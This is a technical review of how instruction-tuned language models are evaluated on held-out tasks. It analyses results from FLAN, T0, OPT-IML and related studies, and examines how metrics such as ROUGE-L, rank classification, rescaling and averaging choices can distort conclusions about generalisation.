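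With no labelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with either kind of misleading template as with instructive ones. The 11-billion-parameter version did about as well with the moderately misleading templates. When Webson and Pavlick trained the smaller T0 on between 4 and 256 labelled examples, it learned as quickly with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Null templates were much worse, so even irrelevant text around the sentences helped.

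T0++, tuned on the most datasets, was the exception. When it was given no labelled examples, its scores differed significantly among all the categories, although Webson and Pavlick thought it still did too well with misleading instructions. Broader tuning may therefore make a model more sensitive to what an instruction means.

These results are evidence against both the instruction-following and the format explanations of T0's RTE score. The model evidently answered according to whether one sentence followed from the other, regardless of the template's instructions. It may have learned to do this from other tasks with two pieces of text and a yes/no answer.

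### Tuning on answers alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the instructions from the tuning data. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,030 good responses to varied requests, replacing each request with an empty string. They then used a language model to judge the tuned model's answers against those of a model tuned on the same responses with their instructions. The model tuned on responses alone won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The base model won 2.4% of the time against the same instruction-tuned model. A second base model, OLMo, gave almost the same result.

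Tuning on responses works because the base model already connects requests with suitable responses. Hewitt and colleagues gave models a request and two good responses, only one of which belonged to it. The Llama 2 base model assigned the matching response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. A base model fails to answer because it assigns other kinds of text an even higher probability than a good response. Tuning on responses raises the probability of responses in general.

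Hewitt and colleagues then tuned models on a single kind of task. Llama 2 won 22.9% of comparisons after tuning only on poems and 23.7% after tuning only on grade-school maths, and in both cases it would answer a request for a recipe with a recipe. Tuning on Python programs gave 16.9%, but chess games gave 2.1%, no better than the base model, so not every kind of tuning works. Even three handwritten rules raised the base model's win rate to 24.4%. The rules made the model gradually more likely to end its response, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

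Tuning a model only on poems holds out nearly every other kind of task, so it is a far more extreme test than FLAN's. If that model can still write a recipe, a good answer to an unfamiliar request is weak evidence that a broad mixture taught a model to follow instructions. Breadth still helped, since the models tuned on one task won only about half as often as the one tuned on varied responses.

The success of tuning on responses alone seems to conflict with FLAN's ablation, where removing the instructions badly hurt performance. The training data could explain the difference. Hewitt and colleagues used full responses, which often make their subject clear, whereas many of FLAN's answers are single labels. A model trained to produce "yes" after one text and a French sentence after another has little indication of why the outputs differ. The tests also differed, and a judge can prefer a fluent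 answer that an accuracy score would mark wrong.

### What learning the format is worth

Even if most of a held-out gain comes from the answer format, a defender of instruction tuning can argue that the gain is still useful. Before tuning, LLaMA gave exactly the right answer to only 4.4% of Kung and Peng's classification items, which would make it useless for sorting customer messages into five categories. The format also transfers to new tasks, since nearly all of the tuned T5 model's answers on unseen classification tasks were valid labels.

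This reply is right about the practical value, but it supports a narrower claim than "the model can do unseen tasks", because a valid label can still be wrong. If the answers come from a known list, restricting the model's output to that list guarantees a valid label without tuning. Learning the form of an answer is more useful for free-text tasks, where no such list exists.

Some evidence also suggests that FLAN gained more than the format. In prompt tuning, researchers freeze a model and train only a short sequence of numerical vectors placed before the input. Wei and colleagues trained ten such vectors on each of eight datasets, for both the base model and a FLAN model tuned without the relevant cluster. With 32 labelled examples per dataset, the base model averaged 63.8 and FLAN averaged 78.1. With the full training sets, the averages were 79.2 and 87.4.

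A full training set should teach either model which answers are valid, so format probably doesn't explain the remaining eight points. Some of the difference could still come from the method, since ten vectors may not bring out everything the base model can do.

### Whether pretraining sets the limit

If tuning mainly brings out existing abilities, tuned models should struggle with the same tasks as their base models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned 90 models to study this. In their main experiment, they tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20,000 examples from 37 of FLAN's datasets, then compared it with the base model on 21 test tasks. The base model was given worked examples and the tuned model was not. Because the tuned model had received far more training data, they focused more on whether the two did well on the same tasks than on which scored higher.

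The scores were significantly correlated, as they were for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data "sets a limiting boundary" on the tasks a tuned model can solve, with some influence from the tuning data. The best evidence for this conclusion comes from the six tasks outside FLAN's clusters. The base model with examples did slightly better than the tuned model on all six, by between 0.8 and 7.2 points, and where the base model scored close to chance, so did the tuned model.

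The correlation itself is weaker evidence. Two unrelated models can also do well on the same tasks, because some tasks are easier than others and some metrics give lower scores. Calculated from the published results for the 21 tasks, the tuned Llama 2's rank correlation is 0.68 with its own base model given examples and 0.65 with the Mistral base model given examples. Nearly all of the correlation would therefore remain even if the tuned model had inherited nothing particular from its own base model. It could still reflect a limit common to all models pretrained on web text, but the difficulty of the tasks would explain it just as well.

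The NLI results also fit the conclusion badly. In the experiment on closeness to the training tasks, the Llama 2 model tuned on everything except NLI beat the base model prompted with examples by 14.8 points on QNLI and 9.7 on MNLI. Even with examples, the base model's QNLI score was barely above chance. Tuning on other tasks helped with this held-out cluster more than examples did. The ability may still have come from pretraining, since worked examples do not always bring out everything a model can do, but then the base model's score with examples can't be the limit for the tuned model.

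### Whether these results apply to current models

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 or earlier, and it is uneven across them. The tuned Mistral model scored 25.4% on SNLI, below chance, although its tuning data included SNLI. On grade-school maths it scored 1.9%, while its base model scored 62.3% when given examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that Mistral often added extra text, and sometimes listed every option and marked its choice with an emoji. Its results therefore reflect answer format as well as ability, so the conclusion about pretraining rests mainly on Llama 2.

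The tuning was also very light, with only a single pass through 20,000 examples. Current developers train on much more data and add reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for solutions that aren't in any tuning dataset. A limit measured after light tuning may not apply to their models. SmolLM3 may be an example, since its best reachable maths score rose after post-training.

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, defend an updated version of the pretraining view, that language models extrapolate from patterns in their training data and the prompt directs them to the relevant ones. In their account, worked examples do this in a base model, and instruction tuning lets a plain request do the same. They limit the claim to text-only models, excluding agents and systems that use tools, and those excluded systems account for much of how people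 use AI in 2026.

Their evidence of failure is also old. In one of their main examples, a test of noticing social blunders, the best models scored 0.4 and children aged nine to eleven scored 0.82. The models were versions of Flan-T5 tested in 2023, so the result doesn't show what current models can't do. Bonial and colleagues say they would accept as evidence against their view a model that still applies its knowledge to new problems after researchers have ruled out help from patterns in its training data. That standard is reasonable, but it is very hard to meet when the training data is unpublished.

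Comparisons with the base model have also become harder to interpret. Hewitt and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers were increasingly putting instruction data into pretraining. A base model trained this way has already had some instruction tuning, so the gap between it and the tuned model understates the effect of instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately added instruction data to pretraining. Measuring what tuning adds to a current model requires a base model with a similarly well-documented history.

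### Instructions that conflict with the usual task

Farajidizaji and Raina ran their test of conflicting instructions on nine datasets. The Qwen3.5 models had to choose incorrect options in multiple-choice questions, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a maths problem.

Their measure is the instruction-following failure rate. Write y for the original correct answer, a for the model's answer to the ordinary instruction and b for its answer to the conflicting one. Then

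failure rate = (number of items with a = y and b = y) / (number of items with a = y).

The rate covers only items that the model can solve, so a weak model does not look obedient merely because it gets the original question wrong. These are the averages over three wordings for one dataset of each kind:

| Model size (parameters) | School reading questions | Film-review sentiment | Arithmetic problems |
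|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest model labelled 82.5% of the film reviews correctly when given the ordinary instruction, and almost always gave the same label when told to reverse it. Larger models followed the conflicting instruction much more often, though not consistently. On arithmetic, the largest model failed more often than the 9-billion-parameter one. On film reviews, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 49.9% of the time on average, but its failure rate varied widely across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 37 points.

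The arithmetic column needs the most caution. The smallest model solved only about 16 of the 180 problems under the ordinary instruction, so its failure rate depends on very few items. The measure also counts any answer other than the original as a success, even if it isn't twice the original. This can't happen with sentiment, which has only two labels.

The study covers one model family, with its step-by-step thinking mode switched off. It also uses familiar kinds of task, so it measures whether a model can override a habit rather than whether it generalises to a held-out cluster.

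Researchers could combine the two tests by giving every held-out NLI item twice, once with the usual instruction and once with an instruction to answer "yes" when the second sentence does not follow and "no" when it does. A model that ignored the instruction would give the same answer both times, so it would be right once and wrong once on each item and average exactly 50%, however good it was at NLI. To score well above 50%, a model would have to do the task and use the instruction.

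## Scoring each task and explaining the large gaps

One model's scores can range from below 3 on one task to above 86 on another. Many of the largest gaps have simple causes, such as answers in the wrong form or a metric that rewards copying, so they are not necessarily evidence that the model generalises to some kinds of task and fails on others.

FLAN's results varied a good deal from one dataset to the next. The table gives accuracy without worked examples, as Iyer and colleagues reprint it:

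| Dataset | Kind of task | Guessing | Base model | FLAN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | NLI | 33.3 | 42.9 | 64.1 | +21.2 |
| MNLI | NLI | 33.3 | 35.7 | 51.1 | +15.4 |
| RTE | NLI | 50 | 73.3 | 78.3 | +5.0 |
| OpenBookQA | Reading comprehension | 25 | 41.8 | 77.4 | +35.6 |
| BoolQ | Reading comprehension | 50 | 81.0 | 80.2 | −0.8 |
| Winogrande | Coreference | 50 | 68.3 | 67.3 | −1.0 |
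| WSC | Coreference | 50 | 81.0 | 80.8 | −0.2 |

Reading comprehension is one of FLAN's successes, but tuning did not improve results on BoolQ, where the base model already scored 81.0%. On commonsense and coreference tasks, Wei and colleagues report that FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven. They attribute this to instructions being redundant when a task amounts to finishing a text.

Results for StoryCloze, in which the model picks the right ending for a short story, suggest that this explanation is correct but depends on the prompt. Iyer and colleagues tested the same models on it in two ways, first with a single prompt adapted from GPT-3's and then with a range of written instructions:

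| Prompt | Base, 30B | Tuned, 30B | Base, 175B | Tuned, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from GPT-3 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| Average over written instructions | 55.5 | 90.7 | 57.0 | 95.0 |

Tuning added nothing with the first prompt and more than 35 points with the others. Iyer and colleagues note that the GPT-3 prompts had already been engineered, while the second row includes some poor prompts. As with T0 on HellaSwag, the size of the gap depends on the combination of task and prompt. But the tuned models with written instructions also scored 10 to 12 points higher than the base models with the engineered prompt, so better prompting of the base models would not have closed the whole gap.

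The gaps in the OPT-IML study are wider. These are results for the 30-billion-parameter model with the settings its developers chose. Nearly all are ROUGE-L scores, though the cause-and-effect average includes some accuracies:

| Category | Level of hold-out | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | Full | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| Cause and effect | Full | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Stereotype detection | Full | 58.9 | 82.3 |
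| Word analogy | Full | 17.2 | 57.8 |
| Toxic language detection | Partial | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Reasoning | Partial | 2.6 | 20.4 |

The level of hold-out does not explain this pattern. Grammar correction and word analogy were both fully held out, and the lowest scores are in a category that Iyer and colleagues class as only partially held out. The cap on large datasets does not explain it either. Across the nine caps they tried, scores without examples stayed between 85.6 and 86.5 for grammar correction, 8.8 and 17.2 for word analogy, and 2.6 and 2.9 for reasoning.

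### How copying earns a high score

Suppose the model's answer has m words and the reference answer has n. Let L be the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is L/m, recall is L/n, and ROUGE-L combines them:

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n).

Now take the sentence "She go to school every day", with "She goes to school every day" as the reference:

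| Model's answer | Words shared in order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| She go to school every day | 5 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| She attends school every day | 4 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| She goes to school every day | 6 | 12/12 = 1.00 |

Returning the sentence unchanged scores 0.83, higher than a perfectly grammatical rewrite. The problem is worse for longer sentences, since copying scores 0.95 if one word in 20 is wrong. OPT-IML's 86 is about what copying would score if one word in seven needed replacing.

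Interpreting the 86 requires the score of a program that copies every sentence in JFLEG, the dataset behind it. Wang and colleagues tested a copying program but report only its average scores, 14.2 over 119 English tasks and 5.4 over 35 tasks in other languages. Those averages are low because most of the tasks call for a label or a short phrase. They note that copying does well on grammar correction and acknowledge that ROUGE-L may be a poor guide to quality there. Iyer and colleagues give no copying score with their grammar results.

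Another of their experiments suggests that the model's knowledge of grammar did not change. When they tuned it on only four clusters, it scored 65.6 on grammar correction without examples, compared with 85.4 after tuning on all 93. With five examples, the two versions scored 87.5 and 87.4. Seeing what an answer looked like was evidently enough to close the gap, so the 20-point rise may reflect learning to return a whole sentence, which a copying program does by design.

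Judging whether a sentence is grammatical is a different task with a different baseline. CoLA, a standard dataset for it, labels sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. Copying the input would score zero, because the answer has to be a label. But about 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a program that always answers "acceptable" reaches about 70% accuracy. Researchers therefore usually report the Matthews correlation:

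MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP and TN are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the model labels correctly. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it labels acceptable, and FN is the number of acceptable sentences it labels unacceptable. A program that always gives the same answer scores 0 by convention, and one that labels every sentence correctly scores 1. A ROUGE-L score of 86 on JFLEG and an accuracy of 70% on CoLA could both come from programs that contain no information about grammar.

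Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare models' answers with the reference answers on 60 tasks, and their scores had a correlation of 0.998 with ROUGE-L across several methods. On classification tasks, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy. These results support using ROUGE-L to rank very different models by overall performance, but they don't validate the score on any single task, least of all one where the input is nearly a correct answer.

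One alternative is to count mistakes. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following* (2023) supplements exact match and ROUGE-L with a grading model that deducts five points for each major error and one for each minor error. If the grader detected the error in "She go to school every day", the copied sentence would score below the rewrite. Bigoulaeva and colleagues replaced exact accuracy with a measure based on similarity of meaning, so that a correct answer worded differently could still count. Both methods depend on a second model, which can also make mistakes.

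### Choosing from a list or writing an answer

For tasks with listed answers, the evaluator can use rank classification or let the model write freely. Wei and colleagues point out that rank classification can be unreliable because a model may divide its probability among several ways of saying the same thing. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.30, "yes" 0.25 and "correct" 0.20. The positive answers total 0.45, but an evaluator who compares only "yes" and "no" will record "no". FLAN's prompts list the options partly to avoid this.

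Wang and colleagues rejected rank classification and had their models write every answer. They considered this a more realistic test of an unseen task, and it is also a harsher one. Untuned OPT with 30 billion parameters scored 40.3 ROUGE-L on their NLI tasks with no examples, 0.9 with two and 42.7 with five. The model can hardly have lost its ability to compare sentences at two examples and regained it at five, so with two it must have written something other than a label.

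The scoring method can also change how well a training technique appears to work. Iyer and colleagues put worked examples into some of the tuning prompts. In one version, this lowered the five-example score from 55.9 to 36.5 on word analogy and from 79.9 to 67.6 on stereotype detection, both of which required written answers. MMLU, which they scored by rank classification, barely changed, going from 36.0 to 35.9. When they separated the examples in the test prompts with two line breaks instead of three, word analogy returned to 55.8 and stereotype detection rose to 81.2. Only the test prompts had changed, so the earlier drops came from the formatting and not from a loss of ability at the tasks.

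Rank classification hides a different failure, in which a model picks the same option every time. On CB, the untuned OPT models with 30 and 175 billion parameters both scored 8.9% without examples, or five of 56 items, so both probably gave one rare label to every item. Tuning raised the smaller model's score to 80.0%, but much of that 71-point gain may come from no longer repeating one label. The smaller model scored 54.0% without tuning when it was given five examples.

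A constant answer can also make a base model look good. On CrowS-Pairs, both untuned models scored 85.5%, with and without examples, while the tuned models scored 22.3% and 34.4%. The four identical scores suggest that the base models gave the same answer throughout, and that this answer happened to be correct for most items. If so, the fall after tuning is a poor measure of how well either model recognises stereotypes. Publishing how often each model chose each option would show whether the base models did this.

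A third possibility is to score the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the reference answer. For a reference of n tokens y₁ to yₙ,

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

*The Right Time Matters* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2024) recommends loss because it was steadier during tuning than ROUGE or exact match and more comparable between collections. Loss also reflects small improvements that leave the written answer unchanged. But it can be steady and still penalise a correct answer. If the reference says "rag", a model that assigns a higher probability to "washcloth" has a high loss, even if both words are correct.

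### Word analogies and the form of an answer

A word analogy item might read "cut : knife. wash : ?", with "soap", "washcloth", "detergent" and "rag" as the accepted answers. Since each accepted answer is a single word, ROUGE-L is almost as strict as exact match. "Soap" scores 1, "You would wash with soap" scores 2 × 1 / (5 + 1) = 0.33, and "sponge" scores 0 because it isn't on the list. Adding five worked examples raises the score from 17.2 to 57.8, probably because they show that the answer should be one word and what sort of word to choose.

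Results from other tuning mixtures suggest the same explanation. Without examples, the model scored 32.5 on word analogy after tuning on four clusters, but only 11.4 after tuning on 16. With five examples, it scored 55.8 in both cases. The extra clusters evidently did not destroy the model's ability to complete analogies, though they may have changed how it answers when it has no example to copy.

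Adding a small amount of dialogue (0.5% of the mixture) had a similar effect. The score without examples fell from 17.2 to 10.4, while the score with five examples hardly changed. Iyer and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model had become worse at giving answers in the required form. They warn against reading too much into a low score in one category. On stereotype detection, for example, the model did worse because it could not follow the output format, not because it had become more biased.

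The speed of learning also suggests that form accounts for much of the early gain. He and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it during training. ROUGE and exact match on unseen tasks rose from about 15 to over 35 in ten steps, after only 160 training examples. That is very little material for learning the dozens of skills in the test set, but it may be enough for learning to answer briefly and stop.

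The number of examples can also change which category looks hardest. Wang and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter model beat the other instruction-tuned models in every category they tested, and trailed a model trained directly on the test tasks. Iyer and colleagues tested it again on three of the 12 categories. The ROUGE-L scores were:

| Category | No examples | Two examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
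| NLI | 55.0 | 64.1 | 62.3 |
| Coreference resolution | 32.3 | 62.3 | 57.1 |
| Dialogue act recognition | 51.1 | 69.6 | 55.8 |

Without examples, coreference resolution looks far harder than NLI. With two examples, the number used in tuning, their scores differ by less than two points. Adding three more examples lowers the score in all three categories, probably because the prompt no longer matches the training prompts.

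### Arithmetic without the working

The reasoning category contained two datasets, GSM8K and StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps to answer. The prompts asked the model to reason step by step, and the reference answers included the working. Most of the tuning data had taught the model to answer without showing any working. In one arithmetic item, Sam went to 14 football games this year and 29 last year, and the target answer for the total is just "43.0".

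A model that has learned to answer this way is more likely to make a mistake, because it has to reach the result without writing down any intermediate steps. Even if the result is right, the missing text lowers its ROUGE-L score. Suppose the reference for Sam's problem were "14 + 29 = 43. The answer is 43.", which has seven tokens if only words and numbers are counted. The bare answer "43" would score 2 × 1 / (1 + 7) = 0.25, while the wrong solution "14 + 29 = 44. The answer is 44." would score 2 × 5 / (7 + 7) = 0.71.

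If the reference is 50 words long, a correct one-word answer scores 0.04. A model that solved every problem but showed no working would therefore score about 4 out of 100, so we can infer almost nothing from OPT-IML's 2.6 about how many problems it solved.

Iyer and colleagues do not describe the answers that scored 2.6, but another of their results supports this explanation. When they put worked examples into the tuning prompts, the reasoning score with five examples fell from 18.3 to 3.3 in one version. They report that such models tended to give short answers even though the examples in the prompt showed the working.

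To fix this, they added datasets whose answers include the reasoning. At 1% of the mixture, these raised the average reasoning score from 12.2 to 31.6. The average covers prompts without examples, where the score rose from 2.4 to 31.3, and prompts with five examples, where it rose only from 22.0 to 32.0 because the examples already showed the model how to set out its working. Doubling or quadrupling the reasoning data brought no further gain. This is consistent with the model mainly learning to write out its steps.

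Iyer and colleagues had 14 reasoning datasets and kept two, GSM8K and StrategyQA, for testing. The others included MATH and AQuA-RAT, both collections of maths problems with worked solutions, and all 14 used the same kind of step-by-step prompt. The two test datasets were therefore unseen under the dataset rule but not under the cluster rule. The earlier mixture contained none of the 14 datasets, although it included simpler arithmetic classed as question answering. The "partial" label fits the reasoning category only after the new data was added, so the rise from 12.2 to 31.6 compares two different levels of hold-out.

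A better experiment would add worked solutions to problems that involve no arithmetic, then test the model on GSM8K and mark only the final number. If the score still rose, the model would have learned to show its working on one kind of problem and done the same on another.

The strongest models of 2026 no longer have serious trouble with grade-school arithmetic. Even the older Llama 3 70B solved more than 90% of such problems when Munjal and colleagues allowed it 20 attempts at each, though very small models can still struggle. But high arithmetic scores are now rarely held-out scores, because developers train on problems of this kind. Current chat models also routinely correct simple grammatical errors, though ROUGE-L on JFLEG would measure that skill as poorly for them as it did for OPT-IML.

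### Rescaling between guessing and training

Raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare because the tasks have different floors and ceilings. One solution is to express each score s as a share of the distance from a simple baseline b to the score c of a model trained on the task:

rescaled score = (s − b) / (c − b).

A score of 0 then means no better than the baseline, and 1 means as good as the trained model. In the table, the last two rows show Wang and colleagues' multilingual model, with a program that repeats the answer from a random worked example as the baseline:

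| Test | Raw score | Baseline | Trained model | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN on SNLI | 43.0 | 33.3 | 91.3 | 0.17 |
| FLAN on ANLI, round 1 | 47.7 | 33.3 | 57.4 | 0.60 |
| FLAN on SST-2 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 97.5 | 0.90 |
| Multilingual model, English tasks | 57.1 | 28.5 | 74.3 | 0.62 |
| Multilingual model, tasks in other languages | 66.1 | 50.3 | 94.0 | 0.36 |

FLAN's raw scores on the two NLI datasets are less than five points apart, but it covered 60% of the distance on ANLI and only 17% on SNLI. The multilingual model's raw score is higher on tasks in other languages, but its rescaled score is lower there because the baseline program already scores 50.3 on those tasks.

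Rescaled scores are only as reliable as their two reference points. The trained models were not upper limits for FLAN. BERT-large's weak result on ANLI raises FLAN's rescaled score there, and on TriviaQA the rescaled score is above 1. A narrow range between the reference points also magnifies noise. On the 1,000 items of ANLI's first round, FLAN's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which becomes 6.6 points after rescaling.

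The baseline should be the best score available without doing the task. For grammar correction, that is the score from copying the input unchanged. If copying scored 85 on JFLEG and a trained model scored 90, OPT-IML's 86 would become 0.2 on a scale where copying is 0 and the trained model is 1.

Subtracting the baseline without dividing by the range only partly solves the problem. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' tuned Llama 2 scored 33 points above chance on tasks from its tuning data and 19 on related tasks. All three related tasks have two options, so a model can score at most 50 points above chance on them. The first group includes two tasks with three options, which raises its maximum to 58. As shares of these maximums, the scores are 57% and 38%, so the first is 1.5 times the second, compared with 1.7 times in the raw figures.

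### An order for diagnosing a gap

When a model does much worse on one held-out task than on another, it makes sense to check the cheapest explanations first:

1. Check the metric. Calculate what it would give to a copy of the input, to a constant answer and to a correct answer without working. If a useless answer scores about as well as the model, or a correct one scores badly, choose another metric.
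2. Check the answer format. Read a sample of outputs and count the valid ones. Where the task has listed options, score it by rank classification as well, and see how often the model picks each option.
3. Check the base model's ability. Give it several worked examples. If it still scores near the baseline, the skill may be missing from the base model.
4. Check how close the task is to the tuning data. A high score may come from a near relative in the mixture, and a low one from having no relative there at all.
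5. Consider a failure to generalise only if the gap remains after these checks.

The first two checks need no new training, and the third needs only another run of the base model. The fourth is harder because category names are an unreliable guide to similarity. Work by He and colleagues suggests another way to identify similar tasks. They presented the tuning data one task at a time and tracked the loss on unseen tasks. For some unseen tasks, the loss dropped suddenly partway through training, at step 150 in one case and step 450 in another. They attribute such drops to the arrival of training examples that closely resemble the test items. Repeating this with a held-out cluster could show which tuning tasks had helped with it.

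MultiWoZ, one of the held-out datasets in the OPT-IML study, shows why the order matters. The model has to keep a structured record of what a customer has asked for. With five examples, the 30-billion-parameter base model scored 87.6 ROUGE-L, so it could at least produce records that closely resembled the reference. Without examples, the model scored 1.6 before tuning and 3.2 after it, which would look like a complete failure to generalise if these were the only scores. The tuned model scored only 40.0 with five examples. Either tuning had made it worse at using examples or it had changed the form of its answers, and finding out which would require reading the outputs.

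## Averaging over tasks and comparing studies

Studies usually summarise their held-out results as an average or a count of wins. These figures can look more precise than they are as evidence about new kinds of task, because they rest on thousands of test examples but rarely more than a dozen held-out clusters. Wei and colleagues evaluated ten clusters, the T0 paper held out four, and Super-NaturalInstructions held out twelve.

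### Sampling examples and sampling tasks

If a model answers a share a of n examples correctly, then

standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n).

FLAN's accuracy is 80.2% on BoolQ's 3,270 examples, with a standard error of 0.7 points, and 78.3% on RTE's 277 examples, with a standard error of 2.5 points. These standard errors estimate how much each score would vary with new examples from the same source. They don't measure how much accuracy would vary across other kinds of task.

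For that, suppose a study holds out K clusters, with J datasets in each cluster and n examples in each dataset. The average gain from tuning then has a standard error of roughly

√(τ²/K + ω²/(KJ) + σ²/(KJn)),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gain among clusters, ω the standard deviation among datasets in the same cluster, and σ the standard deviation among examples. Adding examples reduces only the last term. A study that holds out NLI alone has an uncertainty of at least τ, however many sentence pairs it uses, and it can't estimate τ because a single cluster has no spread.

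FLAN's results give some idea of how large τ is. The table shows the average gain over the base model, without worked examples, in five clusters. For NLI and reading comprehension, it covers the datasets in FLAN's headline comparison with GPT-3.

| Held-out cluster | Datasets | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 3 | 1.5 |
| NLI | 5 | 9.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 16.4 |
| Closed-book questions | 4 | 18.7 |
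| Sentiment | 4 | 25.1 |

The mean of the five gains is 14.2 points and their standard deviation is 9.1, so the standard error is 9.1/√5, or 4.1 points. With only five values, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.8 standard errors either way, from about 3 points to about 25. Sampling examples alone would give a standard error of less than one point.

The same calculation is even less conclusive for T0. Compared with its base model, T0 gained 7.0 points on word sense disambiguation, 8.2 on coreference, 20.2 on NLI and 29.2 on sentence completion, using the median prompt for each dataset. The mean gain is 16.2, with an interval from just below zero to about 33. All four gains are positive, so it would be unreasonable to conclude that the training did nothing, but four clusters are too few to establish how much a fifth would gain.

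Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the clusters were a random sample of all kinds of task. In practice, researchers hold out tasks that have existing datasets and clear answers.

### What counts once

An average also depends on its unit. For FLAN's gains in NLI, reading comprehension and closed-book question answering, the three obvious choices give these results:

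| Unit that counts equally | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Each example | 19.9 |
| Each dataset | 14.2 |
| Each cluster | 14.8 |

The first figure is higher because TriviaQA supplies 37% of the examples and FLAN gained 36.6 points on it. Averaging by example would suit a user whose requests arrived in the same proportions as the test items, but dataset sizes mostly reflect what their makers had the resources to collect. Averaging by dataset gives the most weight to the cluster with the most datasets. Averaging by cluster best fits the claim about new kinds of task, although it depends on debatable decisions about where to draw the cluster boundaries.

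A similar choice arises within a cluster. ANLI has three rounds, which Wei and colleagues count as three datasets. On that count, FLAN averages 56.2% on the five NLI datasets in the headline comparison. Counting the three rounds as one dataset raises the average to 62.9% for the same answers.

This can decide a comparison between studies. Iyer and colleagues compared their 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML model with FLAN on 15 scores and reported averages of 65.7% and 62.3%. Nine of the 15 scores are for NLI, including three from ANLI and two from MNLI. Grouping the scores into their four clusters gives a different picture:

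| Cluster | Scores | OPT-IML 175B | FLAN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 9 | 60.8 | 54.1 | +6.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 2 | 80.3 | 78.8 | +1.5 |
| Closed-book questions | 2 | 70.9 | 70.6 | +0.3 |
| Coreference | 2 | 68.2 | 74.1 | −5.9 |
| Average by cluster | | 70.0 | 69.4 | +0.6 |

Most of OPT-IML's lead disappears. OPT-IML had also trained on other datasets from the two question-answering categories, while each FLAN model had trained on none from the cluster it was tested on. Iyer and colleagues caution that differences in held-out clusters, model size and pretraining make it hard to attribute the lead to their larger collection of tasks. They averaged by category when choosing their own settings, and it would have been better to do the same here.

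Counting wins has the same weakness. Webson and colleagues report that T0 matched or beat every GPT-3 model on nine of 11 held-out datasets. Five of the nine are NLI datasets, including three rounds of ANLI.

### Fifty-six sentence pairs

CommitmentBank (CB), a natural language inference dataset with 56 validation examples, shows how much one small dataset can affect an average. One item pairs "At my age you will probably have learnt one lesson" with the statement that it's not certain how many lessons you'll learn by your thirties.

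FLAN averaged 64.1% on CB across ten prompt templates. The standard error from sampling the 56 items is √(0.641 × 0.359/56), or 6.4 points. Prompt wording adds to this, since the standard deviation across the templates was 14.7 points. If both the templates and the items are samples from larger sets, the combined standard error is √(14.7²/10 + 6.4²), or about 7.9 points. Writing more templates would not reduce the 6.4 points, because every template uses the same items.

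CB makes up 1.6% of the examples in the five-dataset NLI average. Because the average weights each dataset equally, CB contributes about three-quarters of the average's sampling variance.

Wei and colleagues tuned models with and without instructions. The version they tuned and tested with task names averaged 60.2% on NLI, compared with 56.2% for FLAN, which they tuned with instructions. Almost all of this apparent advantage for task names comes from one dataset, CB, on which the version with names scored 83.9%. Without CB, the averages over the other four datasets are 54.3% with task names and 54.2% for FLAN.

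The whole four-point lead therefore comes from CB, where it amounts to about 11 answers, and it probably has more to do with prompts than with training. FLAN's 64.1% is an average over ten templates, some of them poor. Wei and colleagues note that FLAN scored 83.9% with the template that did best on development data. Using that score instead of the average would raise FLAN's NLI result to 60.2%, an exact tie. This scoring is generous to FLAN, but it shows that the experiment can't separate the effect of tuning with names from the luck of a single prompt.

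Comparisons across studies suffer in the same way. These are published CB scores without worked examples:

| Model | Prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Mean of ten templates | 64.1% |
| FLAN | Best template on development data | 83.9% |
| T0 | Mean | 70.1% |
| T0 | Median | 78.6% |
| OPT-IML 30B | One prompt, adapted from GPT-3's | 82.1% |
| OPT-IML 30B | Mean of T0's prompts | 43.2% |
| OPT-IML 30B | Mean of FLAN's templates | 80.0% |

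OPT-IML can score higher than both FLAN and T0 or far lower than both. Webson and colleagues list CB among the datasets on which T0 did better than FLAN. The two models' mean scores on CB differ by six points, or three or four items, which is less than one standard error.

For small datasets like CB, the Wilson interval is safer than the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either way, which is unreliable when there are few items and the score is close to 100%. With prompt tuning on the full training set, FLAN got 55 of the 56 CB items right. The usual interval would extend from 95% to an impossible 102%, while the Wilson interval, which contains the true accuracies compatible with the observed one, extends from 91% to 99.7%.

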